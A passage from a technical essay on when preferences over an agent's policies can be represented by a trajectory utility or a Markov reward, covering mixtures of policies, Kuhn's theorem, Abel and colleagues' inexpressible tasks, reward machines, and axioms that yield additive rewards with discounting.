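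The same thing happens with any two different stationary policies in this environment. Suppose they choose a with probabilities p and q, and a coin selects the first with probability w. The first action is then a with probability m = wp + (1−w)q. A stationary policy with the same lottery would have to choose a with probability m and so produce aa with probability m². But the coin toss produces aa with probability

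wp² + (1−w)q² = m² + w(1−w)(p−q)².

The last term is positive unless p = q or the coin always lands the same way. So the lotteries of the stationary policies lie on a curve, and the straight line between any two points on the curve does not stay on it.

Letting the policy depend on the time step doesn't help. It could then use different probabilities at the two steps, but the two actions would still be independent, whereas under the coin toss they always match. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) treats every action as the choice of a separate team member who acts only once, so an agent without memory is like a team whose members cannot see what the others did. If each member randomises privately, the set of achievable distributions is generally not convex, meaning it doesn't contain all mixtures of its elements.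 If the members' information doesn't depend on one another's actions, a random draw that they can all see makes the set convex, provided we can choose the draw's distribution freely. For our agent, this would amount to recording the coin toss in the state, which changes the environment.

Even an ordinary reward function can violate independence if "mixture" is defined as the average of the action probabilities. One might choose this definition to avoid the problem, because an average of two stationary policies is always stationary and averaging obeys the three rules of Herstein and Milnor's mixture spaces.

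Suppose an agent stands at a door with a second door behind it, and earns 1 for opening both. At either door it can leave instead, which ends the episode with no reward. Policy A opens the first door and leaves at the second. Policy B leaves at the first door, though it would open the second if it got there. Both earn 0, so A ~ B, and independence would require their average to be equally good. But the average opens each door with probability ½ and so earns ¼ in expectation. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B earns 0, as independence requires. Averaging is therefore the wrong operation if we want the axioms to lead to expected utility.

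### How memory supplies the missing mixtures

An agent that remembers its first action can imitate the coin toss between "always a" and "always b" by choosing the first action at random and then repeating it. Harold Kuhn proved a general result of this kind for games in 1953. In game theory, a mixed strategy draws a complete deterministic plan before play begins, while a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision. By Kuhn's theorem, the two kinds of strategy can produce the same distributions over outcomes if the player has perfect recall, meaning that they forget nothing they have seen or done.

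The construction for policies is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be history-dependent policies, and let a coin select π₁ with probability w. For a history h, let W₁(h) be the product of the probabilities that π₁ gives to the actions in h, each at the moment it was taken, and define W₂(h) in the same way. The policy that imitates the coin toss is

π(a | h) = [w·W₁(h)·π₁(a | h) + (1−w)·W₂(h)·π₂(a | h)] / [w·W₁(h) + (1−w)·W₂(h)].

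If the denominator is zero, neither policy could have reached h, and π may do anything there.

To see why this works, let M(h) be the denominator. The numerator is the value of M after the agent adds action a to the history, so each action probability is a ratio of two successive values of M. The product of these ratios along a trajectory ξ is the last value of M, w·W₁(ξ) + (1−w)·W₂(ξ), because the intermediate values cancel and M equals 1 before the first action. The environment's transition probabilities multiply this by the same factor under every policy, so the probability of ξ under π is w times its probability under π₁ plus 1−w times its probability under π₂, the same as under the coin toss.

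For example, suppose a fair coin flip selects one of two policies, which take action a with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. The imitating policy takes action a first with probability 0.55. If the first action was a, the coin flip probably selected the first policy, so the imitating policy takes a again with probability 0.425/0.55, or about 0.77. If the first action was b, it takes a next with probability 0.125/0.45, or about 0.28.

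*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2025) uses this construction in an algorithm for an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. The algorithm first finds a probability distribution over deterministic policies. To convert this into a single policy, it keeps, after each history, only the deterministic policies that would have taken every action so far. It then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and uses them to choose the next action.

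The formula requires the agent to remember its own actions. Remembering past states would not help in the one-state environment, because they are all the same. Kuhn's theorem can fail when the agent forgets. *Quantum Coordination without Conditioning under Restricted Information* (2026) starts from this failure, where information is restricted and no set of local rules can reproduce certain distributions that a single global random choice can. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the theorem to games whose players may be unaware of parts of the game, but still requires perfect recall.

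The converse, that any randomised policy is equivalent to an initial draw among deterministic ones, is simple when episodes have a fixed length. The agent can make all its random choices in advance, one for each of the finitely many histories it might encounter. In endless episodes, imitating a policy that tosses a coin at every step requires a draw over uncountably many deterministic policies, as Main and Randour (2025) point out in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*.

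### What the axioms establish for fixed-length episodes

Suppose every episode lasts T steps. Then there are finitely many trajectories, so a trajectory lottery is a finite list of probabilities. Let K be the set of all lotteries that history-dependent policies can produce in the environment. K is convex by Kuhn's theorem. If a ranking of these policies depends only on their trajectory lotteries, we can treat it as a preference relation on K and state all four axioms using only lotteries in K. The axioms hold on K exactly when some trajectory utility represents the ranking.

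A ranking by expected utility obeys the axioms, which proves one direction. For the other, we can calibrate as in the proof of the VNM theorem, using lotteries in K instead of single outcomes. This gives a function U on K that represents the ranking and assigns each mixture the weighted average of the values of its two parts.

We still have to express U as an expectation. On a convex set of finite lists, any function with this property is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries, so U(A) = c + Σ v(ξ)·A(ξ). Since the probabilities A(ξ) sum to 1, we can add c to every weight by setting u(ξ) = v(ξ) + c. Then U(A) = Σ A(ξ)·u(ξ), the expected value of u.

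The result doesn't require K to contain every lottery over trajectories. K contains them all when the environment is deterministic and has a fixed starting state, as in the button environment, but it is smaller in a random environment. For example, suppose action a leads to x or y with equal probability and action b leads to z. No policy can reach x for certain, so K contains only lotteries in which x and y are equally likely.

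This makes the utility less unique than in the original theorem. In the example, giving x and y utilities of 1 and 1 ranks the policies exactly as giving them 10 and −8 does, because only their sum matters. The ranking therefore doesn't reveal whether x is better than y. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* obtains a utility that is unique up to positive affine transformation, but it assumes preferences over all distributions on trajectories, including those that no policy in the environment can produce.

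Every randomised policy here is a mixture of deterministic ones, so independence implies that some deterministic policy is at least as good as it. A ranking that puts a randomised policy strictly above all the deterministic ones therefore violates independence.

Bovy and colleagues give an example of such a ranking. The agent acts once. In one environment, action a earns 1 and b loses 1, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and the objective is the expected reward in the worse of the two. Each action on its own scores −1, but a fair coin toss between them scores 0. The actions tie, yet their mixture is better than either, so independence fails among policies that the agent can follow.

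The test doesn't work for stationary policies, because a randomised one can beat every deterministic one even when the ranking comes from a trajectory utility. If the trajectories ab and ba have utility 1 and the others 0, the best stationary policy chooses a or b with equal probability at each step and scores ½, while "always a" and "always b" both score 0. The deterministic policy "a, then b" scores 1, but it isn't stationary because it requires memory or a clock.

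### Whether an inexpressible ranking must violate an axiom

In an appendix, Subramani and colleagues use the VNM theorem to question whether anyone needs objectives more general than a trajectory utility. They consider an environment with finitely many possible trajectories, state the axioms for preferences over all lotteries on those trajectories, and assume that preferences over policies follow from the preferences over lotteries. They conclude from the theorem that any policy ordering that no trajectory utility can express must violate continuity or independence, since an ordering is already complete and transitive. They suggest that someone who accepts both continuity and independence might reasonably wonder what use the more expressive formalisms have.

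The argument needs two small repairs. The paper assumes elsewhere that trajectories are infinite and that every action is available in every state. An environment with two or more actions then has infinitely many possible trajectories, and one with a single action has only one policy to rank. The argument is therefore interesting only if episodes have a fixed length or the agent eventually has no choices left.

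We also have to assume that one policy is at least as good as another exactly when its lottery is. The appendix assumes only that a policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is, which allows policy orderings that no trajectory utility represents. Suppose someone prefers lotteries with a higher probability of aa, but ranks policies only by whether that probability is at least ½. The appendix's assumption holds, and the lottery preferences obey every axiom. But with stationary policies, expected utility is continuous in p, and to represent this policy ordering it would have to jump at p ≈ 0.71.

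A larger difficulty remains after these repairs, because the axioms in the appendix concern preferences over all lotteries, while a policy ordering compares only the lotteries that policies produce. This difference is harmless for history-dependent policies, because K is convex and the axioms can be stated on K itself. But Subramani and colleagues study stationary policies, and an ordering of stationary policies can lack a trajectory utility even if it never violates independence among the policies it ranks.

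### A ranking with two peaks

We return to the environment with one state and two-step episodes, and let p be the probability with which a stationary policy chooses a. For any trajectory utility u, the expected utility of the policy is

f(p) = p²·u(aa) + p(1−p)·[u(ab) + u(ba)] + (1−p)²·u(bb).

This is a quadratic function of p, so it can have at most one peak strictly between 0 and 1.

Now suppose someone wants the agent to take one action about three-quarters of the time and the other about a quarter, but doesn't care which is which. They could rank policies by

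g(p) = −(p − ¼)²(p − ¾)².

The policies with p = ¼ and p = ¾ tie for best, with a score of 0. The policy with p = ½ scores −1/256, while "always a" and "always b" score −9/256. Different values of p give different trajectory lotteries, so the ranking depends only on lotteries, as required.

No trajectory utility reproduces this ranking. Since f(¼) would have to equal f(¾), the quadratic f would be symmetric about ½ and so have the form c + k(p − ½)². For p = ½ to rank below p = ¼, k must be positive. But then p = 0, which is further from ½, would rank above p = ¼ instead of below it.

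According to the appendix, this ranking must violate continuity or independence. Independence compares a mixture of A and C with a mixture of B and C. As shown above, no proper mixture of two different stationary policies in this environment is itself stationary. The axiom therefore never applies to two different policies in the set, so no ranking can violate it there.

Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. If we only allow mixtures that are stationary policies, the only mixtures of A and C are A and C themselves, so continuity fails for every ranking with at least three levels. One such ranking is by p alone, which a trajectory utility can represent by giving each trajectory one point for every a it contains. So although independence excludes no rankings within this set of policies, continuity excludes some that a utility can represent.

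### Extending the ranking to all lotteries

A policy ordering for fixed-length episodes has a trajectory utility exactly when it can be extended to a preference relation over all trajectory lotteries that obeys the four axioms. The extension must agree with the ordering wherever the ordering compares two policies. If such an extension exists, the VNM theorem supplies the utility. Conversely, if the utility exists, ranking all lotteries by its expectation gives the extension. We should therefore read Subramani and colleagues' conclusion to mean that if a policy ordering has no trajectory utility, every extension of it to all lotteries violates an axiom.

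We can see where the two-peak ranking breaks down by comparing two coin tosses. One chooses between the best policies, p = ¼ and p = ¾, with equal probability. The other chooses p = ½ with probability ¾, "always a" with probability ⅛ and "always b" with probability ⅛. Both produce the same lottery:

| aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 |

Independence requires a mixture of the two best policies to be as good as either of them, and a mixture of three strictly worse policies to be strictly worse. These requirements conflict because both mixtures produce the same lottery. Someone who holds this ranking can ignore the conflict if they only compare stationary policies. But an agent that can remember one action can produce this lottery by tossing a fair coin for its first action and repeating that action with probability ⅝. The conflict also arises if the designer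 can toss a coin to decide which stationary policy to install.

Conflicts of this kind are the only obstacle when the list of comparisons is finite. Suppose A₁ ≽ B₁, A₂ ≽ B₂ and so on up to Aₙ ≽ Bₙ, with some of the preferences strict. By a standard result on linear inequalities, some trajectory utility agrees with all of them unless mixing the A's and mixing the B's with the same weights can give the same lottery, with positive weight on at least one strict preference. The equation that ruled out a Markov reward for the cleaning robot has the same form, but it compares how often the policies make each transition instead of how likely each trajectory is.

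With infinitely many policies, a ranking can pass all these finite tests and still have no trajectory utility. Suppose we prefer policies with p closer to ½ and break ties in favour of the larger p. For any finite set of policies, we can reproduce this ranking with the function −(p − ½)² plus a tiny multiple of p, but no single multiple works for all policies. The ranking puts 0.6 above 0.4, and 0.4 above every p greater than 0.6. A continuous function f that reproduced it would need f(0.6) > f(0.4) > f(p) for every p > 0.6, which is impossible because f(p) approaches f(0.6) as p approaches 0.6. The ranking can be extended in a way that respects independence, but every such extension violates continuity.

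The conflict shows that the two-peak ranking is irrational if the person cares only about what happens in the two steps, because they are then giving the same prospect two different ranks. But they may care about which policy the agent has. A toss between p = ¼ and p = ¾ is certain to install a policy they like, while the other toss is certain to install one they like less. This difference remains even though a large number of two-step episodes would not reveal which toss was used, if a fresh toss preceded each episode. A person who cares about it rejects the assumption that only trajectory lotteries matter, but does not violate independence.

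Lengthening the episode to four steps removes the conflict, because expected utility can then be any polynomial in p of degree up to four, and g has degree four. One suitable utility function assigns 45 to trajectories with three of one action and one of the other, −59 to those with two of each, and −27 to those with four of the same action. The expected utility of a stationary policy is then 768·g(p), so this function represents the ranking of p that no trajectory utility could represent over two steps. A sum of per-step rewards could not represent this ranking, because with only one state the expected sum is linear in p and has no interior peak.

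## Why a utility over trajectories need not be a sum of rewards

Even if a trajectory utility u represents someone's preferences over all trajectory lotteries, there may be no Markov reward that represents them. A return must be a sum in which a given transition always gets the same reward, apart from discounting, and most functions on trajectories cannot be written this way.

### How much the additive form excludes

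Suppose the cleaning robot starts in the kitchen and works for ten steps, either mopping or sweeping at each one. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible trajectories, and u can assign any number to each. The choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the preferences, which leaves 1,022 free numbers. A Markov reward has four numbers, one for each job in each room, and there is also the discount factor γ. But once the zero and unit are fixed, only two numbers affect the preferences: γ, and how much the choice of job matters in the hall compared with the kitchen.

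This count concerns preferences over lotteries, but we can also count rankings of the trajectories themselves. Over two steps there are four trajectories, which we can rank without ties in 24 ways. A return can produce only eight of these rankings. If mop–sweep has the highest return, mopping must be the better job in the kitchen and sweeping the better job in the hall, so sweep–mop must have the lowest.

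Three steps give eight trajectories, which can be ranked without ties in 40,320 ways. A return can produce only 24 of these rankings. There are four possibilities for which job is better in each room. The second kitchen step always counts γ² times as much as the first, so the hall step can matter more than both, less than both, or an amount in between. Each way, the most important step may or may not outweigh the other two together, which makes six cases for each of the four possibilities.

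Random transitions widen the gap between the number of rewards and the number of possible trajectories. In an environment with four states and three actions, where any state can follow any other, a Markov reward function has at most 48 values, one for each combination of state, action and next state. From a fixed starting state, there are 12¹⁰ trajectories of ten steps, or about 62 billion.

Most of the excluded preferences would be very strange, and these counts don't show that anyone holds them. The owner who wants a different job done in each room is a more useful example because that wish is easy to understand.

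### The different-actions task

Abel and colleagues express the owner's wish in an environment with two states and two actions. Each policy is named by its actions in the two states, in order, so 12 takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21.

Suppose first that actions do not affect movement, although movement may be random. The expected discounted numbers of steps in the two states, d₁ and d₂, are then the same for every policy. If R₁(i) and R₂(j) are the expected rewards for taking action i in the first state and j in the second, then

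J(ij) = d₁R₁(i) + d₂R₂(j).

This has the same form as the cleaning robot's values, so the earlier argument carries over:

J(12) + J(21) = J(11) + J(22),

and 12 and 21 cannot both have a higher value than 11 and 22.

The equation can fail if actions affect movement, but the task remains inexpressible. Abel and colleagues state that it is inexpressible under every transition function and discount factor. We can prove this using policy improvement, a standard result about Markov rewards. If a stationary policy is suboptimal from at least one state, we can change its action in one state and get a policy that is at least as good from every state.

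Suppose that 12 and 21 both rank strictly above 11 and 22. Changing one action in either policy gives 11 or 22, which is worse from the start, so neither 12 nor 21 can be improved in this way. Both must therefore be optimal from every state. Both actions are then optimal in both states, so 11 and 22 are optimal too, which contradicts the assumption.

A trajectory utility has no trouble with the task. For an episode of two steps, let u be 1 if the robot does different jobs in the two rooms and 0 otherwise. If a policy mops the kitchen with probability p and the hall with probability q, its expected utility is

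p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq.

The expected return of a Markov reward would have the form c + αp + βq. This has no pq term, so the robot's gain from mopping the hall cannot depend on what it did in the kitchen.

For endless episodes, we can score each round of kitchen and hall 1 if the jobs differ and 0 if they match, and let u be the sum of these scores, with each round weighted γ² times as much as the one before. With γ = ½, mop–sweep and sweep–mop score 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3, mop–mop and sweep–sweep score 0, and tossing a fair coin in each room has an expected score of 2/3. This utility is bounded and continuous, so the preferences it represents over trajectory lotteries satisfy all four VNM axioms, as well as dominance and weak continuity. The owner's preferences violate only Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, which restricts the form of u.

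### Deciding whether a task has a reward

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. They consider three kinds of task.

Alice may pick a set of acceptable policies. On the stricter reading, all of these must be optimal, while on the looser one, each only has to be better than every unacceptable policy.

She may instead give a policy ordering, which in their setup can leave some pairs unranked.

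She may also rank trajectories of a fixed length in any order. A reward expresses this task if ranking the trajectories by discounted return gives the same order. For example, she can ask Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal within twenty.

The different-actions task gives an impossibility result for each kind. The proof for trajectories doesn't need policies or probabilities. Four trajectories visit the first state and then the second. Together, the two with different actions contain the same state–action pairs at the same steps as the two with matching actions. The returns of the two different-action trajectories therefore have the same sum as those of the two matching-action trajectories, so the different-action trajectories cannot both have higher returns than the other two.

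Policy improvement also implies that if a reward exists for a set of acceptable policies, we can get from any one of them to any other by changing one state's action at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The different-actions task fails this test because 12 and 21 differ in two states and both policies in between are unacceptable. The test also rules out the task of going all the way round a grid in either direction, which Abel and colleagues use to explain the result. The clockwise and counterclockwise policies disagree in many squares, and a policy that follows one in some squares and the other elsewhere may move back and forth instead of going round.

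Passing the test does not guarantee that a suitable reward exists. The set {11, 12, 21} passes, but when actions do not affect movement, no reward can rank these three policies equally and above policy 22.

For a given environment and discount factor, linear programming can determine whether any rewards produce the required preferences between policies. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights that we can calculate in advance, so each requirement that one policy have a higher value than another is a linear inequality. Solving the program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with some positive gap ε or establishes that there are none.

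With a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the unacceptable policies that are one change away, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe. Starting from any other unacceptable policy, a series of improvements leads to an optimal policy, and the last unacceptable policy on the way is in the fringe. So if the acceptable policies beat the fringe, they beat everything else. With four states and three actions, each policy is one change away from only 8 of the other 80 deterministic policies. (The paper's bound on the size of the fringe leaves out the number of states, but this does not affect the conclusion.)

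The algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the length of the task description. With 20 states and three actions, a complete ordering of the deterministic policies has 3²⁰ entries, or about 3.5 billion, so the algorithms are more useful for short lists of comparisons than for complete orderings. They also require that rewards can take any real value. If rewards must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward function exists is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known.

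Alice can combine the inequalities from several environments to look for one reward that works in all of them. Such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has one of its own. In Abel and colleagues' example, the same acceptable behaviour makes the agent settle in state x in one environment and in state y in the other. A reward that depends only on the state would therefore have to favour x in the first and y in the second. A reward for the acceptable actions themselves would work in both, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for richer rewards.

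### How often random tasks fail

To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran the linear program on each set. Their standard setting, described in the paper's appendix, had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95, a random transition function and two acceptable policies. They varied six features one at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, how random the transitions were, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

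In nearly every setting, some sets of acceptable policies could not be expressed by any reward function. More could be expressed when the acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value than when they had to be equal. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

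The test from policy improvement explains the last trend. Two policies can be the acceptable set only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, at most one in ten randomly chosen pairs can therefore be the acceptable set.

These results show that inexpressible tasks are not confined to a few contrived environments. I would not read them as an estimate of how often designers will run into the problem, because nobody chooses acceptable policies at random.

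A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from the rewards that the linear program produces. The environment was a 4 × 3 grid with a goal square, a fire square and a wall, where each move had a 0.35 probability of going sideways instead of in the intended direction. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves at right angles to it and relied on slipping to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained Q-learning with the designed reward and with an ordinary reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, using 50 runs of 250 ten-step episodes for each. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the ordinary reward, it ended slightly short of fully matching one, as expected, since that reward encourages somewhat different behaviour. The experiment covers only a task that a reward can express exactly, so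 it does not show how well an agent would learn when only an approximate reward is available.

### Preferences about states the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample, the environment with an unreachable state, fails for a different reason. An agent starts in the left of two states and never reaches the right one if it takes action 2. The only acceptable policy is 21, which takes action 2 on the left and would take action 1 on the right. But policy 22 also takes action 2 on the left, so it produces the same lottery over trajectories.

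The preference for 21 over 22, unlike the cleaning robot owner's wish, is not about trajectories, so no trajectory utility can represent it either.

Bowling and colleagues reply that policies with identical distributions over histories must be equally good. They also object that achieving such a goal would require an agent to experience outcomes that cannot occur. Abel and colleagues themselves compare the case to preferences that one of Pitis's axioms excludes.

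The reply seems right about the VNM theorem, which concerns preferences between outcomes. A designer can still have good reasons to care what the agent would do on the right, since the model of the environment may be wrong or somebody may move the robot to the other room. But these are reasons to include the possibility in the environment. If the agent starts on the right with probability 0.01, 21 and 22 produce different lotteries. A reward of 0 for the actions that 21 prescribes and −1 for all others then makes 21 the only optimal policy. Changing the environment doesn't help with the different-actions task, which is inexpressible for every transition function, including those under which the agent already visits both states.

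### Paying out the utility step by step

If the reward may depend on the whole history, we can easily express the different-actions task by rewarding the agent after each step with the change in utility, as described earlier. In the two-step version, the robot gets no reward in the kitchen. In the hall, it gets a reward of 1 for mopping if it swept the kitchen, or for sweeping if it mopped the kitchen.

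If the agent discounts its rewards, we have to make the later ones larger to compensate. With γ = ½, the reward at the tenth step has to be 2⁹ = 512 times the change in utility.

This works for every trajectory utility when episodes have a fixed length, because the rewards are just the utility u split across time steps. Finding the reward is therefore no easier than finding u.

For endless episodes, the sum of rewards so far has to converge to u(ξ) along each trajectory ξ. If u is continuous, we can ensure this by setting the sum after each history to the utility of continuing with some fixed action forever. If u is not continuous, this may be impossible.

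Consider again the agent that can press a button or wait, and let u be 1 if it presses only finitely often and 0 otherwise. Suppose the running total of some history-based reward converged to u on every trajectory. Let the agent wait until the total exceeds ½, which must happen eventually because the total would converge to 1 if the agent waited forever. Now let it press once, wait until the total exceeds ½ again, press once more, and so on. The agent then presses infinitely often, so the total should converge to 0, but it exceeds ½ infinitely often.

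Even where history-based rewards work, they take many more numbers to specify than Markov rewards. Over ten steps, a reward for each job after each possible history takes 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 numbers, while a Markov reward takes four. Abel and colleagues leave history-based rewards out of their analysis partly because the number of histories grows so fast with their length that learning becomes difficult. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward.

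The agent also has to see what its reward depends on. Suppose a Q-learning agent sees only which room it is in, and during training it mops and sweeps the kitchen equally often. In the hall, mopping and sweeping then each earn 1 half the time, so both look equally good. An agent without memory may therefore get no useful signal from the reward, even though it needs no memory to carry out mop–sweep.

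### Adding memory to the state

The usual solution is to include the relevant history in the state. For the cleaning robot, we can split the hall into two states, "hall after mopping" and "hall after sweeping". A reward of 1 for doing the other job in the hall then depends only on the current transition. With γ = ½, mop–sweep and sweep–mop each earn ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = 2/3, while mop–mop and sweep–sweep earn nothing.

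This is consistent with the impossibility result because the robot has eight deterministic stationary policies in the new environment instead of four. The new policies connect the two that the owner wanted.

Three changes turn mop–sweep into sweep–mop. Under mop–sweep, the robot sweeps the hall whatever it did in the kitchen. The first change is to make the job in "hall after sweeping" mopping, which has no effect yet because the robot never gets there. The second is to make the kitchen job sweeping, so that the robot sweeps the kitchen and mops the hall. The third is to make the job in "hall after mopping" mopping as well, which gives sweep–mop. Under every policy along the way, the robot does different jobs in the two rooms.

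*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) shows how to add memory to the state automatically. The designer describes the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic that refers to the past, such as rewarding a coffee delivery only if somebody asked for coffee within the last k steps. An algorithm then labels each state with the facts about the past needed to determine future rewards. The result is an ordinary environment with a Markov reward, and an optimal policy there gives an optimal policy for the original problem.

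The amount of memory needed depends on the reward. One bit is enough to reward the agent at every step after it has reached a goal, although a record of the full history would grow forever. If the reward depends on whether something was true exactly n steps ago, the labels have to distinguish every pattern over the last n steps. There are 2ⁿ of these patterns, more than a million for n = 20, and each leads to different future rewards, so fewer labels would not be enough.

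*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the memory as a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment. The automaton changes state when certain events occur, and its current state determines which reward function applies. In one example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the automaton to a second state, and reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only from that state. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The reward is Markov if we combine the states of the environment and the automaton into one state, and the policy must be able to see both.

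A machine with one state gives an ordinary Markov reward. More generally, a finite machine is enough if the reward depends on the history only through finitely many patterns that finite automata can recognise, such as whether the agent has visited a room an odd number of times, or at least ten times. A reward that depends on the exact number of visits, without an upper limit, needs infinitely many machine states. Some risk-averse objectives have the same problem because they depend on the total reward so far.

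With episodes of a fixed length, finite memory is enough, since the state can record the whole history. For the robot's ten steps, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 1,023 states instead of two. With endless episodes and a continuous u, we can choose n so that whatever happens after step n changes the utility by less than ε. Recording the first n steps then gives a Markov reward whose return is within ε of u, though it may still reverse the order of policies whose expected utilities are very close.

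Finite memory doesn't help with discontinuous objectives. A finite machine attached to a finite environment has bounded rewards, so its discounted return is continuous and cannot represent the preference for pressing only finitely often. Consistent with this, Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines, linear temporal logic and limit-average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot.

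*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) identifies another limit of reward machines. They output fixed numbers, so they cannot encode noisy rewards. This matters for modelling the rewards an agent receives, but it doesn't affect a policy ordering, because replacing each noisy reward with its average leaves every expected return unchanged.

A larger state space usually slows learning, but Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce some of the slowdown by letting the agent use its knowledge of the machine. After each real transition, the agent computes the reward it would have received in every other machine state and learns from those cases too. For instance, when the robot mops the hall after mopping the kitchen, it receives no reward, but it can also learn that mopping the hall would have earned 1 if it had swept the kitchen. With tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate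 estimate for every state and action, this method still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

The four VNM axioms do not limit how much memory a trajectory utility needs, so we have to restrict the preferences further to guarantee a reward on the original states.

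## Axioms on histories that produce a reward function

Three groups of researchers have supplied such a restriction, each by adding a condition on how preferences about the future relate to what has already happened. They all rely on the uniqueness part of the VNM theorem, under which two utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. If putting a transition t in front of every history leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, the utility of "t, then h" must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility of h. The constant is the reward for t, and the multiple acts as a discount on everything that follows.

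### Comparing futures without looking back

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, take the outcomes to be the finite trajectories that an environment allows, and assume the four VNM axioms for lotteries over them. Write τ·L for the lottery in which the agent first goes through the trajectory τ and then draws its continuation from L. Their memorylessness axiom says that for every trajectory τ that ends in a state s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s,

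τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

They justify it by arguing that the present state of such an environment contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it should also contain everything needed to compare futures.

The four axioms and memorylessness hold exactly when there are rewards r(t) and positive multipliers m(t) such that the preferences maximise the expectation of a utility with

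u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ),

where the empty trajectory has utility 0. To prove this, fix a transition t and give each lottery L that can follow it the score u(t·L). This score is an expected utility, and by memorylessness it ranks the lotteries as u does. By uniqueness, it equals a constant plus a positive multiple of u(L).

The axiom has to hold for lotteries as well as for single trajectories. Suppose an agent collects coins in a one-state environment, and the utility of a trajectory is the square root of the total. More coins are better whatever the agent already has, so the axiom holds for single trajectories. Suppose the agent can then have either four coins for certain or an even chance of nine coins or none. If it starts with no coins, the certain option has utility 2 and the gamble 1.5. After a trajectory that has brought 16 coins, the certain option has utility √20, or about 4.47,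 and the gamble has (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5, so the ranking reverses and the axiom fails for lotteries.

Some cautious preferences satisfy memorylessness. If the utility is 1 − e^(−G), where G is the total number of coins, a transition that brings x coins has reward 1 − e^(−x) and multiplier e^(−x). Representing this attitude to risk requires a multiplier that varies by transition, because a reward with a single constant discount cannot do it.

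### Conditions that fix the multiplier

Memorylessness allows the ranking of two pasts to reverse when the same future follows both, because it only constrains how futures are ranked after the same past. Suppose a day of rest has reward 1 and multiplier 1, while a training course has reward 0 and multiplier 3. Rest is better on its own, but if a job with utility 5 follows, training is better, since it gives 0 + 3 × 5 = 15 and rest gives 1 + 1 × 5 = 6.

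Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such cases with a stronger axiom, additivity. Take two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in s, lotteries L and M that start from s, any lotteries N and K, and any probability p. Additivity requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K

exactly when the same comparison holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. To see what this does, let L be better than M, and choose N = M and K = L. The comparison then holds when p times the product of the multipliers along τ₁ is at least 1 − p. Since τ₂ must give the same answer for every p, the two products must be equal. One of the trajectories may be empty, which makes its product 1, so every multiplier can be 1 and the utility is a plain sum of rewards.

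This leaves no discounting in the preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh put discounting in the environment instead, as a chance that the interaction ends. If the interaction would otherwise never end, a 10% chance of ending after each step has the same effect on expected reward as a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

Under their strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, only the first and last states matter. The utility of going from s to s′ is then φ(s′) − φ(s) for some function φ on states. This suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where the whole performance counts. The axiom would make all the cleaning robot's policies equally good, because the robot's actions don't affect which room it is in at any given step.

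If the state records the number of coins, the coin collector's preferences satisfy path-obliviousness, with φ equal to the square root of that number. The same preferences can therefore violate the weakest of the three axioms or satisfy the strongest, depending on how the environment is described.

### A discount for each state and action

Pitis had derived the same affine form three years earlier, with prospects as the outcomes. That system assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the time or on how the agent reached its current state. It adds three axioms to the VNM ones:

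- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies generate the same random process from a state, the corresponding prospects are equally good.
- Dynamic consistency: taking action a and then following Π is better than taking a and then following Ω exactly when, once the agent has taken a but before the next state is known, following Π is better than following Ω.
- Horizon continuity, the condition on the distant future described earlier.

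Dynamic consistency plays the role of memorylessness. It gives a reward R(s, a) and a positive discount Γ(s, a) with

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(s′, Π)],

where aΠ means taking a and then following Π, and the expectation is over the next state s′.

Pitis uses the following example to show why Γ should vary. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. Staying on the low path has utility 100, and the other utilities include these:

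| Plan | Starting on the high path | Starting on the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| Stay there forever | 50 | 0 |
| Head down to the low path at once | 70 | 80 |
| Stay one step, then head down | 60 | 70 |

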